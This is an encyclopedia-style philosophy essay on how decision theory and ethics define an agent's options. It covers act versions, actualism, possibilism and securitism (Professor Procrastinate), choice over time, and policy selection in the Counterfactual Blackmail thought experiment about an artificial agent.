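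Demons remain a difficulty. If a demon would strike an agent down before she could decide to turn left, no available control state matches her label for turning left. Schwarz responds much as Hedden does, by restricting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, and admits that this sets aside possible counterexamples. The problem is more worrying when the agent merely suspects that there is such a demon. Her suspicion seems to be a reason against deciding to turn left. But if she does decide to, the demon has not struck, so the probability of the blow is zero on the supposition that she decides to turn left. The score therefore leaves out the danger, just as the score of "ford the creek" left out the rapids. Mullen replaces the doubtful decision on the list with the conditional "if she were able to decide to turn left, she would". This conditional can be true even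 if the demon is there, so its score can take the danger into account, but the option is no longer an act of any kind.

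## How finely options are described

An agent who has full control over her movements still has to describe them before she can list them as options. When she presses a button, she may also be pressing it softly, with her left hand, and on a Tuesday. These are different propositions, and which option ranks best can depend on which of them she lists.

### One button and two lists

Suppose that pressing a button softly is worth 10 to an agent, pressing it hard is worth −20, and leaving it alone is worth 0. She can press with either force at will, but she has not decided which she would use. Conditional on pressing, she gives each force a credence of one half.

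If her list contains only "press" and "leave", pressing scores:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5

Leaving scores 0, so the rule selects it. If her list instead contains "press softly", "press hard" and "leave", which score 10, −20 and 0, the rule selects pressing softly. But pressing softly is a way of pressing, which the rule rejected when the list was shorter.

Adding the raincoat in the umbrella example also changed the verdict, but it introduced a new possibility, while the longer list here only splits one entry into two. With the shorter list, she has to predict the force of her finger, as she would the weather, but with the longer list she chooses it.

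### Bergström's Hamlet and Castañeda's conjunction

Moral philosophers found this problem in the 1960s while examining act consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how its outcome compares with those of its alternatives. They usually compare what would actually happen rather than expected utilities, but the problem is the same.

Bergström (1966), in *The alternatives and consequences of actions*, studied lists of options that are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so the agent must do exactly one of them. In one example, it would be best for Hamlet to marry Ophelia, second best not to marry, and worst to marry someone else, but if he did marry, he would marry someone else. He therefore ought not to marry if the options are marrying and not marrying, but he ought to marry Ophelia if the options are marrying her and not marrying her.

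The argument in Castañeda's *A Problem for Utilitarianism* (1968) needs no assumption about what the agent would do. Suppose that an act is obligatory if and only if it has higher utility than every alternative, and that someone ought to lock the door and turn off the stove. It seems to follow that she ought to lock the door. Both acts would then be obligatory, so if locking the door and doing both are alternatives to each other, each must have higher utility than the other, which is impossible. In *World utilitarianism* (2012), Feldman argues that this is more than a small puzzle for logicians and that act utilitarianism needs to be thoroughly reconceived.

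Requiring alternatives to exclude each other rules out Castañeda's version, because locking the door is compatible with doing both. In *Binary act consequentialism*, Gustafsson (2024) gives as a reason for the requirement that someone who can do two acts together does not face a choice between them. But the requirement does not help with Hamlet or the button, because every list in those examples already meets it. Gustafsson calls the remaining difficulty the problem of act versions. Pressing softly and pressing hard are versions of pressing, and they may have different outcomes from the act itself.

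### The conflict as an argument

For the button, the conflict is as follows:

1. {press, leave} is a legitimate list, because its members are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive.
2. {press softly, press hard, leave} is a legitimate list for the same reason.
3. An agent ought to take the best option on any legitimate list.
4. By 1 and 3, she ought to leave the button alone, so she ought not to press it.
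5. By 2 and 3, she ought to press it softly.
6. If she ought to do something, she ought to do whatever it entails. She therefore ought to press the button.
7. She ought to press the button and ought not to press it.

Rejecting step 6 would not remove the whole difficulty. Steps 4 and 5 already require two acts that she can't do together.

*Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility* (Portmore 2016) derives a strict contradiction about what is permissible. A patient needs an injection. It would be best for the doctor to inject the proper dose, worse not to inject, and worst to inject an improper dose, which would kill the patient. If she injected him, she would give the improper dose, because she despises his race and is forming the intention to kill him. Injecting the proper dose is permissible because nothing has a better outcome. Injecting him must then be permissible too, because she can't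 give the proper dose without injecting him. But injecting him would have a worse outcome than not injecting him, so it is not permissible. No promise or right counts against the best outcome in this case, so Portmore thinks the problem arises for any moral theory that gives weight to consequences.

*Maximalism and the structure of acts* (Brown 2017) states the problem more generally. Suppose that, under some theory, an act is permissible exactly when it has a certain property, such as having the best consequences or conforming to a maxim that everyone could follow. The theory must be false if every act implied by a permissible act is also permissible, but some act with the property implies an act without it.

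### Counting only the most specific acts

Maximalists reject step 1. On their view, the rule applies directly only to maximally specific acts, and "press" is not one of them. A less specific act is permissible if a more specific permissible act entails it. The agent ought to press softly, and she may press because pressing softly entails pressing.

Schwarz's Maximality condition similarly excludes "press" from any list that contains "press softly", because pressing softly entails pressing. Portmore still counts pressing as an option, but denies that its own outcome determines whether it is permissible.

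A two-drug example supports the idea that less specific acts inherit their status from more specific ones. Giving a patient both drugs would cure him, giving neither would leave him in pain for life, and giving only one would kill him. The doctor has a grudge and is going to give him just one. If she gave him drug A, she would not give him drug B, so he would die. The same is true if she gave him B. But she ought to give him both, so she must be permitted to give him each. Portmore concludes that the permission to give A must come from the permission to give both, since the outcome of giving A could not explain it.

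An agent who can think of a number greater than 1 can also think of one greater than 2, or greater than 3, and each description entails the one before. If the series has no end, no description is the most specific. Portmore therefore stops dividing an option once further division would make no difference to anything that matters. If thinking of a number above 10 wins a million dollars, thinking of 11 is specific enough, even though there are endless ways of thinking of larger numbers. In the button example, force matters but the choice of finger presumably does not. This keeps the lists manageable, but nobody can finish a list before knowing which differences affect the ranking. So the two stages that Hedden separated, identifying the options and ranking them, are not fully independent.

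Even the most specific acts may not be specific enough. Gustafsson's *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions* (2014) objects that maximalism can't always distinguish forming two intentions at once from forming one now and the other later. Portmore illustrates the objection with a game. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains an unknown amount, possibly a debt. If you agree to play, you later take either the transparent box or both. After agreeing, you learn that the opaque box contains $1 if you already intended to take both boxes when you agreed, and $1,000,001 otherwise. One player recklessly forms that intention at the start and ends up with $1,001. Another forms it only after hearing the news and ends up with $1,001,001. Yet both perform the same acts of agreeing to play and taking both boxes.

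Portmore replies that maximally specific options should include forming beliefs, desires and intentions as well as voluntary acts. This distinguishes the two players, but it means that an agent could not carry out some options simply by deciding to, because people do not form intentions at will, as Kavka showed with his toxin puzzle. In a 2014 paper, Gustafsson instead proposes ranking exhaustive combinations, each containing all and only the acts that the agent would perform together.

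Changing the score instead of the list would also remove the conflict. Gustafsson notes that if the value of an act is the value of the best way of doing it, then an act that is right on one list is right on every list that contains it. Pressing would then score 10 even on the two-item list. But this score doesn't account for the chance that she will press hard, however likely that is.

### One privileged list, or a separate "ought" for each

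Perhaps only one list is relevant on each occasion. Then either step 1 or step 2 is false, but something must determine which. Erik Carlson observes in *Alternatives and Consequentialist Principles* that the answer is not obvious even to someone who knows all the empirical facts and has a satisfactory account of what agents can do. Castañeda (1972) complained that an opponent had given no sufficient condition for a list to be relevant.

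Jacek Hołówka, reviewing Bergström's book in *Myślenie teleologiczne w moralności*, notes that Bergström also asks how to recognise the relevant list but finds no answer. Hołówka thinks the question is badly put. Bergström groups acts by the moment at which someone could do them, which makes unrelated acts alternatives to each other, whereas people deliberate about a particular moral problem and consider overlapping alternatives together. This may explain why nobody at a sickbed worries about every other use of the next minute. Hołówka's point does not help with the button, because both lists concern the same problem at the same moment.

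Another response is to keep both lists and make "ought" relative to them. Relative to {press, leave}, the agent ought to leave, and relative to the longer list, she ought to press softly. These verdicts are consistent, just as someone can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter proposed a related division in 1986. To determine what an agent ought to do at a given time, they compared the most specific acts. To determine whether she ought to do a particular act, they compared doing it with not doing it. Gustafsson objects that this makes the same act both wrong and not wrong. In the button case, leaving is wrong when compared with pressing softly, but not when compared with pressing. Distinguishing two senses of "ought" would avoid the contradiction, but we would then need to justify which kind of list each sense uses.

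Relative verdicts also leave open which one the agent should follow. They sound plausible partly because another person might sensibly advise her not to press. But if that adviser can influence only whether she presses, not how hard, the adviser can only encourage or discourage her. The agent has more options because she also controls how hard she presses.

### Comparing each act with not doing it

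Gustafsson's 2024 paper defends the view, which it traces to Jeremy Bentham, that an agent ought to do a voluntary act if and only if its outcome is better than the outcome of not doing it. This view rejects step 2, because each relevant list contains only an act and its negation. If the view is applied to expected utilities, the agent ought not to press, because pressing scores −5 and not pressing scores 0. She also ought to press softly, because that scores 10 and not pressing softly scores less, whether she would then leave the button alone or press it hard.

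Gustafsson accepts both conclusions and rejects the principle in step 6. Carlson had argued that incompatible instructions can't help anyone decide what to do. Gustafsson replies that an agent can escape an obligation by changing the facts that create it, as well as by fulfilling it. Once she decides to press softly, she expects that any pressing will be soft, so pressing scores close to 10 and she is no longer obliged to leave the button alone. If she leaves it alone, she violates her obligation to press softly. Pressing softly is therefore the only way for her to do everything she ought to do.

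This reply makes the status of an act depend on what the agent does or, in the version with credences, on what she expects to do. Gustafsson counted such dependence against maximalism in 2014. The 2024 paper argues that it is harmless because the agent needs to know only the outcome of each combination of acts, and the best combination involves no wrongdoing. The practical advice is then the same as in the 2014 proposal, but the two still differ on which individual acts the agent ought to do.

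The view can have alarming implications for individual acts. In a case from the philosopher Jacob Ross, a child asks her grandfather for water, and he is about to give her a glass of arsenic by accident. He could instead give her drain cleaner, which would injure her severely but not kill her. The view implies that he ought to give her drain cleaner if he would otherwise give her arsenic. Gustafsson points out that, on this view, he also ought to give her water and does wrong if he gives her anything else, but the view still implies that he ought to give her drain cleaner.

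Gustafsson's positive argument is that an agent ought to do something if and only if not doing it is wrong. "Not pressing softly" is not on the maximalist's list of options, because the agent could fail to press softly either by pressing hard or by leaving the button alone. A maximalist therefore has to explain wrongness in two ways. Pressing hard is wrong because it has a worse outcome than pressing softly, while not pressing softly is wrong because it rules out what the agent ought to do. Gustafsson finds it odd for one kind of wrongness to have two explanations. Portmore's two-drug example makes this seem less odd, because in that case the status of each injection plainly depends on whether it is part of giving both.

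In *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism*, Nair (2022) examines another rule, which goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore. An agent ought to do an act if and only if its outcome is better than that of every available act she could not do along with it. Pressing softly meets this condition. Leaving the button alone fails it because pressing softly is better, and pressing fails it because leaving the button alone is better. The table also uses Nair's assumption that an act is permitted unless the agent ought not to do it.

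| View | Leave | Press | Press softly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximalism | wrong | ought to | ought to |
| Compare with not doing the act | ought to | wrong | ought to |
| Compare with every incompatible act | permitted | permitted | ought to |

Nair proves that Moore's rule never requires two acts that the agent can't do together, and thinks this may count in its favour over the other theories that judge each act by its own outcome. But all of these theories, including Moore's, must give up the principle in step 6. Moore's rule also permits the agent to leave the button alone while requiring her to press it softly. This is hard to accept if permission to take an option means that she can take it without failing to do what she ought. Maximalism avoids this problem.

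### Closing one's eyes

Schwarz describes a case in which excluding less specific options is not enough. Someone will reward you for closing your eyes unintentionally and punish you for closing them intentionally. You can't make yourself close them unintentionally, so you sensibly decide to keep them open. If they do close, it will most likely be by accident.

Suppose the reward is worth 10, the punishment −10 and keeping your eyes open 0, and your credence that closing them would be unintentional is 0.9. "Close my eyes" then scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, so the rule selects it. But if you follow the rule, you will close your eyes intentionally and receive the punishment.

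Maximality excludes "close my eyes" if "intentionally close my eyes" is also on the list. But a list containing only "close my eyes" and "keep them open" satisfies Maximality, because neither entails the other. It also satisfies Ability and Cover, since you can do either and choosing "close my eyes" would lead you to close them intentionally. The shorter button list satisfies Maximality too, but it fails Cover because it has no separate entries for pressing softly and pressing hard. The description of closing your eyes must also specify that the closing results from your choice. If the option is to decide to close them, as on Hedden's account, it scores −10.

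### Disjunctive options

"Press the button" is a disjunction of two more specific options, pressing softly and pressing hard. Leaving such a disjunction on the list along with its parts may seem harmless, as long as it can be best only when its parts are equally good. According to Schwarz, J. H. Sobel argued in 1983 that this condition holds in evidential decision theory, which uses Jeffrey's formula to score an option by what the agent expects given that she takes it, but denied that it holds in causal decision theory, which scores an option by what would happen if she took it.

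The evidential result follows from averaging. Let *A* and *B* be options that exclude each other. For any outcome *o*:

*P*(*o* | *A* or *B*) = *P*(*A* | *A* or *B*) × *P*(*o* | *A*) + *P*(*B* | *A* or *B*) × *P*(*o* | *B*)

Multiplying by the utility of *o* and adding up over all outcomes gives:

*EU*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A* | *A* or *B*) × *EU*(*A*) + *P*(*B* | *A* or *B*) × *EU*(*B*)

The two weights add up to 1, so the disjunction can't score higher than both *A* and *B*. If both weights are positive, it can equal the higher score only when *A* and *B* tie. In the button example, each weight is one half, so the disjunction scores −5, between −20 and 10. Averaging doesn't help in the eyes example, because unintentionally closing them raises the average, but you can't choose to close them unintentionally.

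In causal decision theory the weights can change with the state of the world. Suppose that one of two buttons pays 10 and the other nothing, and the agent thinks each arrangement equally likely. She knows that if she pressed one button or the other, a hidden magnet would draw her hand to the one that pays, though she could resist it and press whichever she chose. Pressing the left button would not change which button pays, so that option scores 5, and so does pressing the right one. "Press left or right" scores 10, more than either of its parts, because if she pressed one or the other, she would press the one that pays.

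That score is useful to her only if she can let the magnet guide her hand. Doing so would be a third specific act, which belongs on the list under its own description. If she can only choose left or choose right, none of her choices is worth 10.

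## Single acts, plans and policies as options

Pressing a button takes only a moment, but writing a review or giving up smoking requires further choices along the way. A person may be able to do each part of such a task when its time comes, yet be unable to ensure now that she will do them all. Philosophers disagree about whether completing the task is one of her options now.

### Professor Procrastinate

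Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) gives the best-known version of an example that Holly Smith published in 1978 as Holly Goldman. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book he is the best person to review. If he accepts and writes the review, the outcome is worth 10. If he declines, someone less suitable writes it, and the outcome is worth 5. If he accepts and never writes it, no review appears, and the outcome is worth 0. Nothing would prevent him from writing the review, but if he accepts, he will put it off until it is too late.

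If the list contains only "accept" and "decline", accepting scores 0, because the professor would accept and then not write, so he should decline. If the list splits accepting into "accept and write" and "accept and not write", accepting and writing scores 10 and comes out best. The calculation is similar in the button case, but there the agent decided how hard to press as she pressed. The professor will decide next month whether to write, and perhaps nothing he does today can settle that decision.

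Most writers on the case assume there is a fact about what he would do. If he instead has credence *p* that he would write after accepting, accepting scores 10*p*, which is higher than the score for declining only when *p* is above one half. His doubt affects the score of "accept", but it doesn't settle whether "accept and write" should be listed as an option with a score of 10.

Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, describe the dispute as one about whether facts about what an agent would freely do help determine her obligations. The two sides can agree about what the professor is able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes two accounts of ability that Goldman proposed. On the earlier account, an agent can do something later if some sequence of acts leads to it and she will be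 able to do each act once she has done the ones before it. On this account, the professor can accept and write. On the later account, an agent can do something later only if she would do it if she now wanted to. The professor can't accept and write in that sense if no wish he has today would last. Goldman changed accounts because an instruction is of no practical use to an agent who would fail to carry it out whatever she now intended.

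### Actualism

Actualists evaluate an option by what would happen if the agent took it, including what she would freely do afterwards. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 5, so the professor ought to decline.

*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) reproduces a passage in which Jackson and Pargetter separate this claim about evaluation from the choice of an option set, which they think depends on the question, as it did for the button. They therefore also hold that he ought to accept and then write, since that is the best course he could follow. He can't do that and also decline, but they themselves insist that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything he ought.

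They reply that the professor ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted, so if he did accept and write, he would have had no obligation to decline. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes this reply, which anticipates Gustafsson's reply about the button.

Hedden points out that this works only for what the professor ought to do given the facts. If what he ought to do depends on his beliefs, he ought to decline because he now believes that he would not write. Writing next month would show that the belief was false, but he would still hold it today. In that version, whatever he does, he fails to do something he ought to do. Goldman and the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, who developed actualism independently of each other, framed their versions to avoid such clashes.

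Actualism also seems too lenient. A conscientious colleague given the same invitation would have to accept it and do the work, whereas the professor gets a free month because he is lazy. Jackson and Pargetter can answer that he still violates his obligation to accept and write. An actualist who has dropped that obligation in order to avoid the clash must say that the professor does nothing wrong by declining, and can criticise only his character.

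Schwarz raises a different problem in *Why would you do that?*. To evaluate accepting, we have to imagine the professor accepting, although he has every reason not to. If we adjust his beliefs and desires so that accepting makes sense, we may end up imagining a man who cares more about his duties and would finish the review, in which case accepting would score 10. If we leave his beliefs and desires alone, we have to imagine that he accepts because of a glitch in his brain, and people who notice they have done something for no reason tend to stop and undo it. The score of 0 assumes that he accepts in an ordinary way and remains as unreliable as he is.

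### Possibilism

Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do something if and only if it is part of the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. The professor's best series begins with accepting, so he ought to accept. This view preserves the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them, and it does not treat the professor's laziness as an excuse for declining.

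But if the professor accepts, as possibilists say he ought to, he will bring about the worst outcome. Suppose the missing review is worth −1,000 instead of 0, because the book's author will lose her job without it. The best series of acts is still worth 10 and still begins with accepting, so possibilists still require him to accept.

Possibilists reply by distinguishing unconditional obligations from conditional ones. The professor has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write. The two obligations are consistent, but since he knows he won't write, only the conditional one helps him answer the editor's letter.

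A friend who knew him well would tell him to decline because she, like the adviser in the button case, can't control what he does afterwards. Feldman, a possibilist, accepts that she would give this advice but denies that it is true. He compares her with someone looking after a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, one should not tell him to turn right.

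That reply is less convincing when nobody else is involved. In an example from Christopher Woodard, Smith would gain most by buying a plane ticket and boarding the plane, but she is afraid of flying and won't board even if she buys the ticket. Buying it therefore seems foolish. Woodard argues that if her predictable failure matters to what is prudent, the professor's should matter to what is right. Michael Zimmerman answers that possibilists treat the two cases alike, because what matters in both is what the agent controls. This avoids the asymmetry, but it commits him to holding that Smith ought to buy a ticket she will waste.

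### Securitism

Portmore, in *Opting for the Best*, asks whether we should hold fixed the agent's present beliefs, desires and intentions or her predictable future misbehaviour when we assess an option. Portmore's view, securitism, is that a course of action is an option only if the agent's present attitudes could secure it. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, say more exactly that an agent can secure a set of acts at a time if she can form an intention at that time and would perform all the acts if she formed it. In their example, Stella would follow a first act with the wrong second act whatever she now intended. She therefore cannot secure the better pair of acts and has no obligation to perform it.

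The cases of two professors show where securitism differs from the other views. Both will fail to write if they accept. The first could not form any intention today that would last until the deadline. The second would write if he made a firm resolution today, but he is going to accept without making one.

| | No resolution would last | A resolution would last, but he won't make one |
|---|---|---|
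| Actualism, comparing accepting with declining | decline | decline |
| Possibilism | accept | accept |
| Securitism | decline | accept |

The verdicts in the right-hand column support securitism. That professor fails because he does not make a resolution today that he could make, so his failure does not excuse declining. If he accepts without resolving to write, he follows only half of the instruction and still ends up with 0, but he could have prevented that when he accepted.

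The main objection to securitism concerns agents in the left-hand column whose faults are worse than laziness. Suppose a man can greet a rival politely and leave (10), insult him and leave (−5), or greet him politely and then hit him (−50). Unless he vents his anger with an insult, he will hit his rival, and no resolution he could make now would stop him. Greeting and leaving is therefore not securable, so under securitism he ought to insult his rival. A man with a better temper would have no such obligation. Securitism thus excuses people for their characters, as actualism does, but only when no intention they could form at the time would overcome the fault.

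Timmerman and Cohen defend a hybrid view that gives "ought" two senses. The man is morally obligated to greet his rival and leave, and the insult is wrong. In a separate, practical sense that takes his shortcomings into account, he ought to commit the lesser wrong now to prevent the greater one. This fits the way people talk about such cases. It also requires two option sets, one of what he could do over time, for judging him, and one of what he can now ensure, for guiding him.

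### Only present decisions, and Chisholm's paradox

Hedden, who counts only present decisions as options, reaches the same verdict as securitists about the first professor, but for a different reason. The professor can decide to accept but not write, decide to accept and leave the writing open, or decide to decline. If people can't make decisions they expect to abandon, he can't decide to accept and write. Even if he can, that decision scores 0, like the others that involve accepting, because he expects not to carry it out. So he ought to decide to decline. Because this verdict depends on his belief about his future conduct, a reliable professor who wrongly thought he was a procrastinator ought to decide to decline too, though securitists would tell him to accept.

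Hedden uses this to dissolve a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Adapted to the professor, it consists of four plausible statements:

1. He ought to write the review.
2. It ought to be that if he writes the review, he accepts the invitation.
3. If he believes that he won't write the review, he ought not to accept the invitation.
4. He believes that he won't write the review.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that he ought to accept, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, does not allow both. Some philosophers respond by changing the logic, and others by reinterpreting the conditionals in 2 and 3. Hedden rejects 1 and 2 as false. The professor cannot write the review, or make the conditional in 2 true, by deciding today, so no "ought" applies to either. The conflict arose because his options seemed to divide up in several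 ways, but at any moment he has only one set of options, which are the decisions he can make then.

A drawback of the solution is that it also makes statement 1 false of a conscientious reviewer with a deadline next week, since at most she ought to decide to write.

Hedden also denies that the account is too lenient towards the professor. If weakness of will is a failure of rationality, the professor can be criticised for being unable to control what he does later by deciding now. If he is reliable today but was weak in the past, and his record misleads him, the criticism applies to his past self. If he has no good evidence that he would procrastinate, he can be criticised for believing that he would. He escapes criticism altogether only if he was misled by evidence he got through no fault of his own, and then he seems not to deserve any.

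### Whether a sequence of acts can be irrational

If only present decisions are options, it makes no sense to say that someone ought or ought not to perform a whole sequence of acts. Hedden draws this conclusion and applies it to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A 20-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist but knows he will be an equally fervent rightist in middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes, which would cancel out the first gift.

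At 20 he prefers to sign, whatever he will do later, and at 60 he will prefer to give to the right, whatever he did earlier. But at both ages he would rather make neither gift than both. His two selves are like the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither betrays than if both do.

One could argue that the nobleman's preferences are irrational because he cannot do everything he ought to do. He ought to make the early gift, he ought to make the late gift, and he ought not to make both. Philosophers have used arguments of this form against many kinds of preference, including those that money pumps exploit. Hedden replies that the pair of gifts was never an option, so no "ought" applies to it. Only the two decisions can be assessed, and each assessment depends on what the nobleman believed when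 he made that decision.

Suppose he believed at 20 that his later self would carry out whatever he decided. Then he should have decided to give early and not late, and it was a mistake to sign the contract and leave the rest undecided. If he did make that decision and then changed his mind at 60, both decisions were rational, and his mistake was believing he could bind his later self. If he never believed he could, signing the contract and making the later gift were both rational, even though together they wasted $100,000.

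Some readers will take this as a reason to doubt the theory. Hedden mentions one alternative, that rationality requires the ability to bind one's later self. On that view the nobleman is irrational even if each decision was the best he could make, because a rational person could have bound himself to his early decision. Treating one person as two players may seem reasonable for the nobleman, whose politics reverse between 20 and 60, but it is harder to accept for the professor, whose two selves are a month apart and want much the same things.

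It is also unclear what counts as a sequence. Buying groceries could be one act, or a sequence of stepping out of the door, walking to the shop and putting fruit in a basket. Hedden counts it as an advantage that the theory need not say which, because someone can decide on an act of any length. Dmitri, a commenter on Schwarz's post, suggests that if the review were due in thirty minutes, we might treat writing it as a single option and ignore the chance that the professor would get distracted by Facebook. But we might equally say that he can only start writing and will face another decision in ten minutes, in which case that chance affects the score.

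### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

So far the professor's failure to write has gone unexplained. Economists have tried to explain such failures by preferences that change over time. In 1956 Robert Strotz showed how this can happen to someone who merely cares less about later outcomes. Suppose that writing the review will take the professor 6 units of effort in September and bring him 10 units of benefit in October, and that he divides the value of anything by one plus the number of months until it arrives. In August, writing is worth −6/2 + 10/3, or about 0.33, so he plans to write. In September it is worth −6 + 10/2 = −1, so he doesn't. If each month of delay instead multiplied values by 0.8, writing would be worth 1.6 in August and 2 in September, and he would keep to his plan. Discounting by a constant factor, called exponential discounting, never reverses his preference between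 writing and not writing, because each passing month rescales the effort and the benefit equally.

The example becomes a decision tree with two choice points. In August he accepts or declines. If he accepts, he decides in September whether to write. The table uses the original utilities for August and adds a column for how he will feel in September, when he will still enjoy having the commission but care more about his free evenings.

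| Course | Utility in August | Utility in September |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, then write | 10 | 3 |
| Accept, then don't write | 0 | 4 |
| Decline | 5 | 2 |

A naive chooser picks the best plan by his current preferences, takes its first step, and then chooses again at the next step. In August the professor picks "accept, then write" and accepts. In September writing is worth 3 to him and not writing is worth 4, so he does not write. He ends up with the worst result on the list by his August preferences, which is worth 0.

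A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last choice. He predicts that in September he will prefer not to write, so he rules out the plan "accept, then write". That leaves declining, worth 5, and accepting without writing, worth 0, so he declines. Strotz called this approach consistent planning, and Peter Hammond developed the contrast between naive and sophisticated choice in the 1970s.

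A sophisticated chooser will also look for ways to bind himself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew lash him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Suppose the professor can leave a deposit with a colleague, who will keep it if the review is late. The arrangement is a nuisance that lowers his August utility by 1, and losing the deposit would lower the September utility of not writing from 4 to 1. He would then write, since the utility of writing is 3, which is more than 1 even if the nuisance lowers it slightly. Accepting with a deposit is worth 9 in August, more than declining. The deposit changes which plans he will carry out, so it adds a course to his list.

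A resolute chooser, in the sense Edward McClennen defended in 1990, adopts the plan worth 10 and carries it out because he adopted it. He needs no deposit and saves its cost. McClennen argues that the professor prefers the result of being resolute to that of being sophisticated in both August and September. Even in September, he would rather have accepted and written (3) than have declined (2). A person who can't cooperate with himself over time therefore does worse by the standards of both his earlier and later selves.

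The opposing argument is that by September he can no longer decline, so the 2 is out of reach and he has to choose between 3 and 4. Hammond generalized this into a requirement that an agent treat a choice the same way whether it stands alone or comes at the end of a larger tree. A resolute chooser violates this requirement because he writes the review if he planned to in August, but would not write it if he faced the same two courses in September without any history.

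McClennen has to reply that an earlier plan can be a reason to act. That is plausible when someone has promised another person, but less so when he could release himself from the plan without losing anything. Even if this is right, it helps only people who respond to such reasons. The professor in the original example will not write if he accepts, so he is not resolute, and he can't become resolute by adding a resolute plan to his list of options.

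### Policies and a blackmailer who predicts them

A policy is a plan that specifies an act for each situation the agent might face, including those that never arise. Usually the best policy is to do whatever is best in each situation, so choosing between policies gives the same result as choosing acts one at a time. The results can differ when someone else responds to the policy itself.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. An AI researcher known for honesty obtains the agent's source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher has built a virus that would crash the market and cost them both at least $150 million. Once the virus is released, it will stop only if the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus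 only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so an agent that evaluates acts by their effects pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent would refuse, the researcher would gain nothing by releasing the virus, so the agent never faces the choice.

| Policy if the virus is out | Does the researcher release it? | Result for the agent |
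|---|---|---|
| Pay | yes | −$100 million |
| Refuse | no | 0 |

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a decision procedure should compare policies, pick the best, and then look up what that policy requires in the current situation. They call this policy selection. They argue, among other things, that an agent loses nothing by selecting policies, because it can always choose the policy of doing what looks best after each observation. An agent that decides afresh after each observation can't always behave as the best policy requires.

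With a perfect predictor, the agent never has to carry out its refusal, but the policy is harder to follow if the predictor can make mistakes. Suppose the researcher always releases the virus against agents that would pay and, with probability *e*, mistakenly releases it against an agent that would refuse. Refusing then costs an average of 150*e* million dollars and paying costs 100 million, so refusing is the better policy as long as *e* is below two thirds. But the virus will still be released against some agents with that policy. Each of them then has to lose $50 million more than it would by paying, even though the policy has already failed to prevent the release.

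A critic can reply that a policy is worth choosing only for an agent that can bind itself to it. If the agent will reconsider once the virus is out, and will then pay, "refuse" is not an option for it, just as "accept and write" is not an option for Professor Procrastinate. The researcher responds to what the agent would really do, not to what it has announced. If the agent can bind itself in advance, no new decision rule is necessary, because binding itself is an ordinary act with good effects, like the professor's deposit. Soares and Fallenstein agree that an agent that evaluates acts by their effects would pay for the chance to commit itself to refusing before anyone steals its code. On the critic's view, an agent that missed its chance to commit should pay the researcher.

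The reply is strong for people, who mostly can't fix their future conduct by choosing a rule, but weaker for a machine whose designer decides how it will choose. Such a machine needs no separate act of commitment, because its program already determines whether it will pay. Soares and Fallenstein approach the problem from the designer's side, where "build an agent that refuses" is an option. Their approach does not settle what an agent should do if it was built to reconsider and the virus has already been released.

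An opportunity to bind oneself is not always enough, either. In a variant called Retro Blackmail, the researcher predicts the agent's behaviour from a copy of its original code, and the agent can modify itself only after the researcher has obtained the copy. If the agent considers only what its own modification would cause, it reasons that the modification can't affect the copy. If the researcher concludes from the copy that the agent will pay, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and an agent committed to refusing would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So the agent leaves itself unmodified. If it is certain that the copy would do the same, it would even give up $49 million to avoid the modification. Soares and Fallenstein object that the copy runs the same program and will reach the same conclusion, so the agent should imagine both of them committing to refuse or neither.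 Functional decision theory, unlike causal decision theory, allows the agent to imagine its choice that way.

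## Choosing when not every option has been considered

An agent who might face any of ten situations, with two possible acts in each, has 1,024 policies to choose from. Hardly anyone would compare them all, and most people don't compare every option even on much shorter lists. They choose from the few options they have thought of, so how they come up with those options can matter as much as how they rank them.

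### What an agent can do, knows of and evaluates

Suppose a woman can have dinner at any of the 40 restaurants in a town, but she has heard of only 12 and compares 3. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon separated the alternatives open to an agent from the subset that the agent "considers". The options the woman is aware of need a separate set, because thinking for longer might remind her of the other nine restaurants she has heard of but won't produce any of the 28 she hasn't. She may also know of a restaurant that closed last week and wrongly believe she can eat there.

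Suppose the best of the 3 restaurants is worth 6 to her, the best of the 12 is worth 8 and the best of the 40 is worth 9. The rule then picks a different restaurant from each list. If what she ought to do depends on what she believes, as Hedden holds, she is hardly at fault for missing the restaurant worth 9. Whether she should have remembered the one worth 8 depends on how much effort it would have taken to go through the rest of the 12, which the formula has no term for.

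*Options as mentalia*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, defines options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that agents take to be feasible for themselves and can use to guide what they do. On the view common in economics, every restaurant in town is an option for someone deciding where to eat. On a compromise view, the mind only filters a list of options that exists in the world. According to the abstract, the compromise doesn't fit a painter deciding what to paint, because she makes up her candidates instead of finding them.

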